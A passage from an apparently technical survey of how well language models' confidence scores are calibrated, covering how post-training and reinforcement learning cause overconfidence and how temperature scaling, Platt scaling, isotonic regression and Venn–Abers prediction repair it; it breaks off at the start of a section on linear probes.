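OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, with reliability diagrams for the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU. The ECE rises from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the report a notable exception among developers' publications.

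Both figures cover the probabilities of all four options, which can make the error look smaller than it is for the chosen answers. Suppose a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 and is right on 80% of questions. Its ECE is 0.2 for chosen answers but only 0.1 over all options, because three quarters of the probabilities are zeros, and these are wrong only when the model chooses the wrong answer.

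Overconfidence also varies widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Of the answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

A post-trained model has different weights from its base version, and users normally reach it through a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effects of these two differences by testing six open-weight models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base version, the post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version with its chat template. The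 table shows the ECE of the answer-token probabilities.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

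The change in weights caused most of the loss of calibration, and the template added a little more. Together, post-training and the template raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but the Brier score got worse for all six models, so the higher accuracy did not make up for the worse calibration.

P(True) also became less well calibrated in all six. Its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B with the chat template. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage gave a higher ECE than P(True) for every model in every condition.

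### Why predicting text should produce calibration

A base model learns by minimising the log loss on the next token. This objective has no explicit term for calibration, or even for answering questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how calibration could still arise.

They group answers by meaning, as in the sampling method described earlier, and define the model's confidence c in its answer to a question as the total probability of the largest group. If the model is calibrated, the largest group is correct for 70% of the questions where c = 0.7.

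Now suppose that it is right only 60% of the time on those questions. A simple change would then reduce the model's loss. Multiply the probability of every text in the largest group by 6/7, and the probability of every other text by 4/3. The group's total falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the rest rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the probabilities still sum to 1. In the 60% of cases where the right answer belongs to the largest group, the loss goes up by ln(7/6) = 0.154. In the other 40% it goes down by ln(4/3) = 0.288. The average change is

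0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

The model could make this improvement without learning any new facts, so if training reduces the loss effectively, the model should already have made it.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They consider every reweighting of the form

p̃(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) · exp(τ(c)) if text z is in the largest group, and p̃(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

Here x is the question and τ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping texts, and any distribution of questions and reference answers. A model is perfectly calibrated in the sense above if and only if no reweighting of this form lowers its expected loss.

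A short calculation shows why. Take all questions with confidence c, and let a be the share of them on which the largest group is right. The reweighting changes the average loss on these questions by

ln(1 − c + c · exp(τ)) − aτ

At τ = 0, the change in loss is zero and its slope is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c > a, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, c < a, so a slightly positive τ lowers the loss. If c = a, the slope is zero, and no value of τ can lower the loss because the change is convex in τ.

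### What remains conjecture

The theorem connects calibration to loss, but it does not show that training removes every useful reweighting. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further claims to show that, and they have only partial support for each.

One assumption is that training a base model finds every easily learned improvement. This assumption comes from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved a related but weaker result. They showed that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that those adjustments cannot improve. Real training does not fully minimise the loss, but it may well find improvements this simple.

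The other claim is that the reweighting is easy to learn when the model can predict its own answer. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting probabilities before the answer exists. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France, answers that mean "Paris" form the largest group, and τ has the same value as before. If a response that begins with "Paris" always ends up in that group, the model should multiply the probability of this first token by 0.64. If a response that begins with "It" ends up there half the time, the factor for "It" is 0.82. (The model then rescales all the token probabilities to sum to 1.) The model therefore needs to estimate how likely each beginning is to lead to each group of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from such estimates, but they don't prove that training would find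 it.

The model only needs to be able to predict which answer it will give, not whether that answer is right.

Even if the whole argument holds, it establishes only confidence calibration, which means that the probability of the model's most probable answer is calibrated. For the full list of probabilities to be calibrated, the model would need to have exploited a far larger family of reweightings, which is too large to learn efficiently.

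The argument also depends on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, for example, because people often write the misconceptions tested there as facts. But Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA with lettered options, so a question's topic alone may not determine whether calibration fails.

### Tests of the explanation

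If this explanation is right, base models that answer immediately should be calibrated. Models trained with an objective other than the log loss may not be. Models that reason before answering may also be miscalibrated, because they cannot predict their answer in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (grade school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples, all answered with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple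 text matching was not enough. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard boundaries between bins.

Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with model size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options. A small model may be able to predict how it will answer a trivia question and still be poor at matching answers to letters, although neither study tested this.

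The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually in the direction of overconfidence. To find out which kind of post-training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B:

- the base model
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses and still uses the log loss
- a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each of many pairs.

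The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The explanation predicts this, since DPO is the only one of these methods that does not minimise a proper loss. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and the DPO version also had the most training on new data.

To test the role of self-prediction, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights to output the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems immediately, without any working. They did this for three response styles, giving 15 cases. Where the added weights failed to reproduce the distribution, the original model also tended to be badly calibrated. The weights failed when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This method needs no answer key, so it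 might help detect poor calibration on questions whose answers nobody knows. So far, the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of problems.

### Base models that reason are underconfident

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated, on both sets of mathematics problems. This happened because the study measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and accuracy as whether that answer was right. Suppose 30 of 50 responses to a problem end in 42 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers. The model's confidence is then 0.6. Over many problems of this kind, the most common answer is almost always right, so 0.6 is far too low.

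The same 0.6 can be a good probability that a single attempt is right. If 60% of the model's attempts at each problem succeed, it is exactly that probability. A user who reads one response could adopt 0.6 as a credence in its answer, while a user who takes the most common of 50 answers should be nearly certain. Whether the model counts as underconfident depends on which answer the user relies on.

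Post-trained models that reasoned step by step showed a mixed pattern. They were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and training makes the responses with high rewards more probable. For mathematics, code and other tasks where software can check the result, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

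Such a reward has a different optimum from the log loss. Suppose that, given everything the model can extract from a question, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, whereas the expected log loss, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.7. The same information therefore leads to different probabilities under the two objectives. Like the person in the previous section who says "red" every time, a model at q = 1 no longer shows how strong its evidence is.

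Training on human preferences can add to the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise two explanations of the resulting overconfidence. Leng and colleagues found that these reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not the responses are correct. Xiao and colleagues describe a "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that might be right.

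Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but that a single temperature adjustment corrected most of the error. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

### Answer tokens that repeat a conclusion

The probability of a model's answer token has a further defect when the model reasons before it answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two tests used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and science, and two asked whether a message was safe or unsafe. The paper calls its starting models "base", but they appear to have already gone through post-training.

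They sampled 64 responses per question and read the probability of the token that stated the final decision. This probability was above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the samples, depending on the model and the test, and it was this high for both right and wrong decisions. On CommonsenseQA, one of the multiple-choice tests, the smallest model's probability was above 0.99 in 98% of its samples, but its accuracy was only 67%.

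A second experiment suggests why. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning about a question with reasoning from a different question that led to a different answer. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer that the inserted reasoning supported, again with a probability close to 1, even though reasoning about another question gave no good grounds for certainty. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token merely extracts the conclusion of the preceding text.

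This is P(a | q, r) from the previous section, so it depends on the reasoning already written. Counting the final answers of many samples avoids that dependence, but those counts can also be miscalibrated, as the results for post-trained models on mathematics show.

The finding also explains why rewarding right answers does not restore calibration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and if nearly every response ends in near-certainty, few if any express suitable doubt. Yaldiz and colleagues add that training would push up even a well-calibrated decision-token probability of 0.7, raising it each time the answer earned the reward.

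Their training results fit this account. On CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning reduced the smallest model's error rate from 33% to 26% and its ECE from 0.30 to 0.24. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the ECE improved almost entirely because accuracy did. Supervised fine-tuning on the decision token reduced the ECE to 0.07, with an error rate of 31%.

The supervised models answered without reasoning and the others reasoned first, so differences between the two methods' results may not be due to the training objective alone. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its results on the test set, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

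### Training for calibration

If rewarding right answers produces overconfidence, developers could try including calibration in the objective. Yaldiz and colleagues do this by training the reasoning with ordinary reinforcement learning and the decision token with an added log loss. The target for the decision token is a probability of 1 on the chosen option when it is right, and an equal probability for every option when it is wrong. The table gives the results for the largest model, with accuracy in brackets.

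| Test | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 (81%) | 0.06 (81%) | 0.15 (84%) | 0.11 (82%) |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 (92%) | 0.04 (92%) | 0.05 (94%) | 0.02 (96%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.17 (82%) | 0.04 (88%) | 0.11 (89%) | 0.07 (88%) |
| XSTest | 0.15 (84%) | 0.07 (87%) | 0.14 (86%) | 0.06 (89%) |

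The calibration term lowered the ECE on every test with little or no loss of accuracy. The training examples came only from CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, so the improvement carried over to the other two tests.

The choice of targets limits how well this method can calibrate a model. If a decision has probability a of being right and there are K options, the average target for the chosen option is a + (1 − a)/K. With two options and a = 0.6, this is 0.8, so even perfect training would produce an overconfident model. On OpenAI Moderation, which has two options, accuracy was 88%, and this effect alone would account for about 0.06 of the remaining 0.07 ECE. A target of 0 for wrong choices would remove the bias in principle, but Yaldiz and colleagues avoided very low targets because they could make the model's decision contradict its own reasoning.

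In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training for accuracy and calibration with a single objective creates a conflict, because the parameter changes that most increase accuracy work against those that reduce calibration error. Their method, DCPO, separates the two objectives. On mathematics and programming tests, it matched the accuracy of a standard reinforcement learning method and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

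Other recent work trains the model's stated confidence instead of using answer-token probabilities. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes an approach in which the model reports a confidence with its answer and receives a reward that includes a proper scoring rule, such as the negative Brier score. A reward for correctness alone gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately. The paper's own method, CREDO, also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs sharply from the reported confidence, such as confident mistakes. It had the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's tests on mathematics and code.

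*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training reduced overconfident errors without harming reasoning accuracy. But a proper scoring rule does not guarantee a useful range of confidence values. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models' stated confidences start out bunched around a few values and stay bunched throughout reinforcement learning, even though the reward penalises miscalibration. The cause resembles what Yaldiz and colleagues found for decision tokens, since the reward can do little to reinforce values that the model seldom tries. The paper's remedy is supervised training before reinforcement learning, with targets that combine the model's success rate on a question with the correctness of the particular response.

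### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Post-trained models have one more source of error when they are asked to check their own answers. Their chat template marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, which gives them an explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's. Kadavath and colleagues noted that base models lack this.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether authorship affects a model's confidence in an answer. They showed post-trained models an MMLU question with a proposed answer, either in the user's message or in the assistant's. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message, with increases ranging from 0.07 for Qwen3 30B to 0.31 for Gemma 3 4B. ECE was also 0.10 higher on average. Stated confidence rose by 0.18 when models gave it as a percentage and by 0.27 when they used phrases such as "somewhat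 high".

Some increase would be reasonable, because if a model is right on most questions, its choice of an answer is evidence for that answer. In this experiment, however, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. Three out of four were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. A model that treated authorship as evidence would therefore have given wrong options too much probability, which may account for part of the loss of calibration.

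This probably does not explain the whole effect. On GSM8K, where the answers were the models' own, presenting them as such still raised the ECE of P(True) by an average of 0.14. The models gave more weight to their authorship than their accuracy justified. But the effect varied a good deal and was close to zero for the two larger Qwen and Gemma models on GSM8K.

The same bias appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial model, on MMLU. Its P(True) was 0.08 higher for answers in the assistant's message, and the ECE rose by the same amount. Users can reduce the error without retraining by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right.

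## How much can temperature scaling and other recalibration repair?

People who use a post-trained model usually can't undo the training that made it overconfident, but they can correct its scores afterwards. Recalibration fits a function g to the model's scores on answers already marked right or wrong, then replaces each new score s with g(s), leaving the model unchanged. Methods differ in which functions they allow, but all assume that new questions resemble the ones used for fitting, so a function fitted on one kind of question can fail on another.

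### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. The user picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced the method for neural networks after finding that modern image and text classifiers were mostly miscalibrated. For one network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

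With two options, dividing the logits by T also divides the log-odds by T:

g(p) = σ(ln(p/(1 − p))/T)

A probability of 0.99 has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. Dividing this by a temperature of 2.5 gives 1.84, which lowers the probability to σ(1.84) = 0.86 and the odds from 99 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. The same temperature turns 0.9 into 0.71 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

Fitting T is easy because the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this minimum, the average log loss on the labelled answers equals the average loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct. The method also works for users who can see only probabilities, because raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

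Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear transformation of the logits with this property. They also show that it can do harm if the model happens to get every labelled question right. Lower temperatures then keep reducing the loss, so the best T is 0, which would give the top option a probability of 1 on every future question. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this.

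### Platt scaling and the missing constant

Temperature scaling divides log-odds by a positive number, which cannot change their sign. With two options, the favoured one therefore keeps a probability above one half at every temperature. With K options, the top one's probability cannot fall below 1/K. This limit matters when a model favours "True" for most of its own answers but fewer than half of them are right.

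Temperature scaling does not fully correct the inflated score from the table in the first section. That score gives 0.98 to answers that are right 90% of the time and 0.8 to answers that are right 30% of the time. The temperature with the lowest log loss, about 3, changes these values to 0.79 and 0.61, so the second is still about twice as high as it should be.

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a constant:

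g(p) = σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0. For the inflated score, a = 1.22 and b = −2.53 give 0.9 and 0.3. The constant b multiplies all the odds by exp(b), as a change in the prior odds would in Bayes' rule.

In fits to real models, the constant is higher when the model is more accurate. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open-weight models on three sets of mathematics word problems. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and Platt scaling of its P(True) gave a = 0.53 and b = 0.48. On GSMHard, a harder set, its accuracy was 35%, and the fit gave a = 0.57 and b = −1.74. The slopes are nearly equal, but a P(True) of 0.99 becomes 0.95 on GSM8K and 0.71 on GSMHard.

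Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied temperature scaling, which lacks Platt scaling's constant, to the stated confidence of eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, and Shen fitted each recalibration map on 200 questions. Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across one half, so if every confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it, the ECE must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test, the fitted temperature reached Shen's upper limit of 100. One of these was Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, which had an accuracy of 22.4%. Temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276 and reached 0.283, while Platt scaling reached 0.060.

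Questions with several options allow more flexible recalibration methods. Matrix scaling multiplies the K logits by a fitted K × K matrix and adds a fitted constant for each option, so four lettered answers require 20 parameters. Unlike a temperature, it could correct a model's preference for a particular letter. But its extra parameters can also fit chance patterns in the labelled data. Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised the ECE of the 100-class network above from 0.165 to 0.255.

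Even with unlimited labelled data, neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling guarantees calibration, because each finds the best-fitting curve of a fixed shape, and the true relation between score and accuracy may have a different shape.

### Histogram binning, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction

Other methods let the data determine the shape of the recalibration curve. Histogram binning sorts the labelled answers into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's answers that were right, so ten bins require ten fitted numbers. The method doesn't require these numbers to rise with the score, so a bin of higher scores can by chance get a lower number than a bin of lower scores.

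Isotonic regression finds the function with the lowest squared error among all those that never fall as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the outcomes by score and, wherever a value is higher than the next one, replaces both with their average. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The number of distinct values depends on the data. Outputs of exactly 0 and 1 are a weakness, because the log loss becomes infinite if even one of those predictions is wrong.

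Venn–Abers prediction uses isotonic regression to produce two probabilities instead of one. For each new answer, it fits the labelled data twice, once with the new answer added as wrong and once with it added as right. Say the new score is 0.85. Adding it to the five answers above as wrong creates a run of 1, 0, 0, which averages to p₀ = 0.33. Adding it as right gives p₁ = 1. The wide gap reflects how little five answers can establish. A user who needs one number can merge the two:

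p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) = 1/(1 − 0.33 + 1) = 0.6

If the labelled and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, this method guarantees that the probability matching the true outcome (p₁ for a right answer and p₀ for a wrong one) is perfectly calibrated. But the user doesn't know which of the two that is, and the guarantee doesn't cover the single number made by merging them.

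Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied Venn–Abers prediction, a recalibration method based on isotonic regression, to the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They fitted it on about 2,500 questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on 10,156 others. Venn–Abers prediction was consistently better calibrated than temperature scaling. With two options, it also has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of temperature, because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, which changing the temperature doesn't affect.

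### Measured gains on questions like those used for fitting

In the most encouraging early result, Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration they found in answer-token probabilities after RLHF with a temperature of 2.5, and the same value worked on three evaluations. A single temperature can do this if post-training mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, so that all the log-odds grow by about the same factor. Kadavath and colleagues mention related evidence from a gender-bias test, where the post-trained models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

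Ma and colleagues found that the best temperatures for more recent models ranged from 1.67 to 4.48. They averaged the token probabilities of the final answer, which the models gave after writing out their reasoning. The table shows the results on GSMHard, with 919 labelled problems for fitting and 400 for testing.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | Fitted temperature | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
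|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 0.62 | 2.37 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 0.73 | 2.27 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 32% | 0.64 | 2.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 0.19 | 3.62 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 0.30 | 4.48 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the error for the first three models, even though their accuracy was far below one half. The floor of one half did not apply because an answer token shares probability with the whole vocabulary rather than with a single alternative.

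Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all 15 combinations of model and problem set. This may be due more to temperature scaling's lack of a constant than to the merits of isotonic regression. For P(True), Ma and colleagues instead compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in eight cases and isotonic regression in six, with one tie.

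Platt scaling does not always work so well on token scores. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the logits of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU and reduced the ECE on held-out questions from 0.183 to 0.090. The ECE on the questions used for fitting was almost the same, at 0.091. Too little data would have produced a gap between these two figures, so the remaining error probably comes from the shape of the curve that Platt scaling fits.

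Stated confidence responds to recalibration in a similar way. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four recalibration methods on half of each model's answers and tested them on the other half. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ECE was 0.568 before recalibration, 0.302 after temperature scaling and 0.008 after Platt scaling. On MMLU, where the same model's initial ECE was only 0.176, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026), and histogram binning raised the ECE to 0.232.

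In Shen's tests, which also used stated confidence, Platt scaling reduced the ECE in 21 of 22 cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC-Challenge, the case that was already best calibrated, where the ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033. A fitted map adds some error, so it can worsen calibration when there is little to correct.

The largest comparison of methods, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 2,000 experiments on image classifiers and models for tabular data, but does not include language models. For two-option problems, Platt scaling of the log-odds and two closely related methods with three parameters did best on average. Smooth curves generally beat methods based on bins, including ordinary isotonic regression. Berta and colleagues ranked methods by Brier score and warn that the ECE favours binning, which may partly explain why isotonic regression looks better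 in studies that rely on the ECE.

### One map or several

A single recalibration map corrects every score of 0.9 in the same way, whatever the question. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, give an example where different questions need different corrections. Their small text model, Laya, assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing an answer. They tested these probabilities on 1,065 synthetic items, such as customer-support messages to sort by topic.

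The initial ECE of 0.073 looks acceptable partly because opposite errors cancelled. Average confidence was 0.22 too high on questions with 12 options and 0.05 too low on those with three to five. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the overconfident group probably pushed the temperature up, which worsened calibration on the larger, underconfident group. Fitting a separate temperature for each type of question and number of options cut the average ECE across these groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

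The groups can also be found automatically. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, took the token probabilities of 14 models that repaired or revised computer code, grouped similar inputs, and fitted a separate Platt curve to each group. These local curves gave better calibration than a single curve, mainly when the models revised code in response to a reviewer's comments.

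This approach addresses calibration within kinds of question, the second of the five tests in the first section, but only for the groups someone has chosen. Each extra group also needs its own labelled answers.

### What no map can restore

Recalibration adds no information about which answers are right. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, a recalibration map can improve reliability but cannot raise resolution above what the original scores allow. A map can also reduce resolution, and the ECE does not measure that loss, so Berta and colleagues judge maps by how much they improve the Brier score.

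Strictly increasing maps, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope or temperature scaling of a two-option score, leave the AUROC unchanged. In Shen's experiments, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Gemma 3 1B had an accuracy of 25.5% on ARC-Challenge and an AUROC of 0.52. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but because its score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the score can be calibrated only by staying close to the model's accuracy, about 0.25, on nearly every question.

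With more than two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question but can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on one question, and 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 on another. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.43 and 0.55, so the model is now more confident on the second question than on the first. The AUROC can therefore change a little in either direction.

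Isotonic regression can lose part of the ranking because it merges neighbouring scores. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. A user who wants to accept the most reliable 30% of answers may then have to choose between accepting 10% and 60%.

Recalibration has little information to use when scores crowd together near 1, as they often do after reinforcement learning. For the two Qwen3 models in the table above, the ECE before recalibration almost exactly equals the error rate, so nearly every answer had a score close to 1. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.03, but much of this may come from giving most answers a probability near the overall accuracy of 81%. Differences between scores such as 0.999 and 0.99999 can still carry information, since they are large on the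 log-odds scale, but rounding destroys that information. If software stores a probability as exactly 1, its log-odds are infinite and no temperature can lower it.

When a confidence score is poor, replacing it may help more than changing how it is recalibrated. Ma and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning. This average tended to rise over the course of responses that ended in a right answer and fall in those that ended in a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the average had an ECE of 0.053 without recalibration, compared with 0.166 for the answer tokens alone. For code, Lin and colleagues got the best calibration from the lowest token probability in the output, since one wrong token can break a program.

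### How many labelled answers are enough?

A recalibration method with few parameters needs few labels. Khan and Misri found that temperature scaling got close to its lowest error with about 10 labelled items per group. To reach a similar level, Platt scaling needed about 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 items per group, Platt scaling did best. Another language model wrote and labelled all the items, and real labels may be noisier.

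Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled problems were enough to greatly improve the answer-token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B. Fewer were enough for the harder problem set than for the easier ones. Overconfidence shows up only in mistakes, and a random sample of easy questions contains few of them. A model with 96% accuracy has about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 50 questions, and a temperature fitted to a sample without mistakes would fall to zero.

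Ma and colleagues suggest sampling wrong answers more heavily. This changes the base rate, so the fitted scores are too low on ordinary questions unless the user corrects for it. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), and half the answers in the fitting sample are wrong. If the sampling depended only on whether the answers were right, adding ln 19 = 2.94 to Platt's constant restores the correct odds.

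Checking a recalibration takes more data than fitting it, because chance alone raises the ECE. Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated score and found that its ECE could reach about 0.05 with 681 items and 0.20 with 25. Many of the differences between methods reported above are smaller than 0.05 and come from a few hundred test questions, so they are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The reductions in ECE from 0.6 or 0.7 to below 0.1 are far too large to be due to chance.

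Extreme probabilities are the hardest to establish. If n independent answers with similar scores are all right, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit on their true error rate:

1 − δ^(1/n)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. At δ = 0.05, it takes 59 right answers in a row to show that the error rate is at most 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With 200 right answers the limit is 1.5%, and with two mistakes among the 200 it is about 3.1%. All these answers must have scores at the top of the range. If only one answer in ten scores that high, a user has to label about 3,000 answers to show that the error rate among the high-scoring ones is at most 1%.

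Each method fills this gap in the evidence differently. If the highest-scoring labelled answers are all right, isotonic regression gives later answers in that range a probability of 1. Venn–Abers prediction is more cautious. When a new score lies above n right answers in a row, and lower scores have a clearly worse record, p₀ = n/(n + 1) and p₁ = 1, which merge to (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes 98 right answers to reach 0.99. Platt scaling and temperature scaling extrapolate from the more numerous moderate scores, and a few hundred labels can't show whether the fitted curve still holds at the top. This matters because going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about ten.

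Shen used the Clopper–Pearson limit to decide when a model could answer without human review. Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was demonstrably within a set maximum, and reduced δ to account for the number of thresholds tried. With 200 labelled questions per test and a maximum error rate of 20%, only 3 of the 22 combinations passed. At 10%, none did, even though Qwen2.5 14B got only about 8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions wrong.

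## How well calibrated are linear probes?

Recalibration can only use the information in the score it corrects. A linear probe uses the model's activations, which are thousands of numbers instead of one, so it may separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same score. Researchers fit it, like a recalibration map, on answers already marked right or wrong. Recent studies found probes far better calibrated than the confidence that models state in words. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when researchers also fit the competing score to labelled answers.

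### How researchers build a correctness probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built probes for two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They went through these steps for each model:

1. The model answered about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA. It reasoned first, then wrote a fixed marker, its answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
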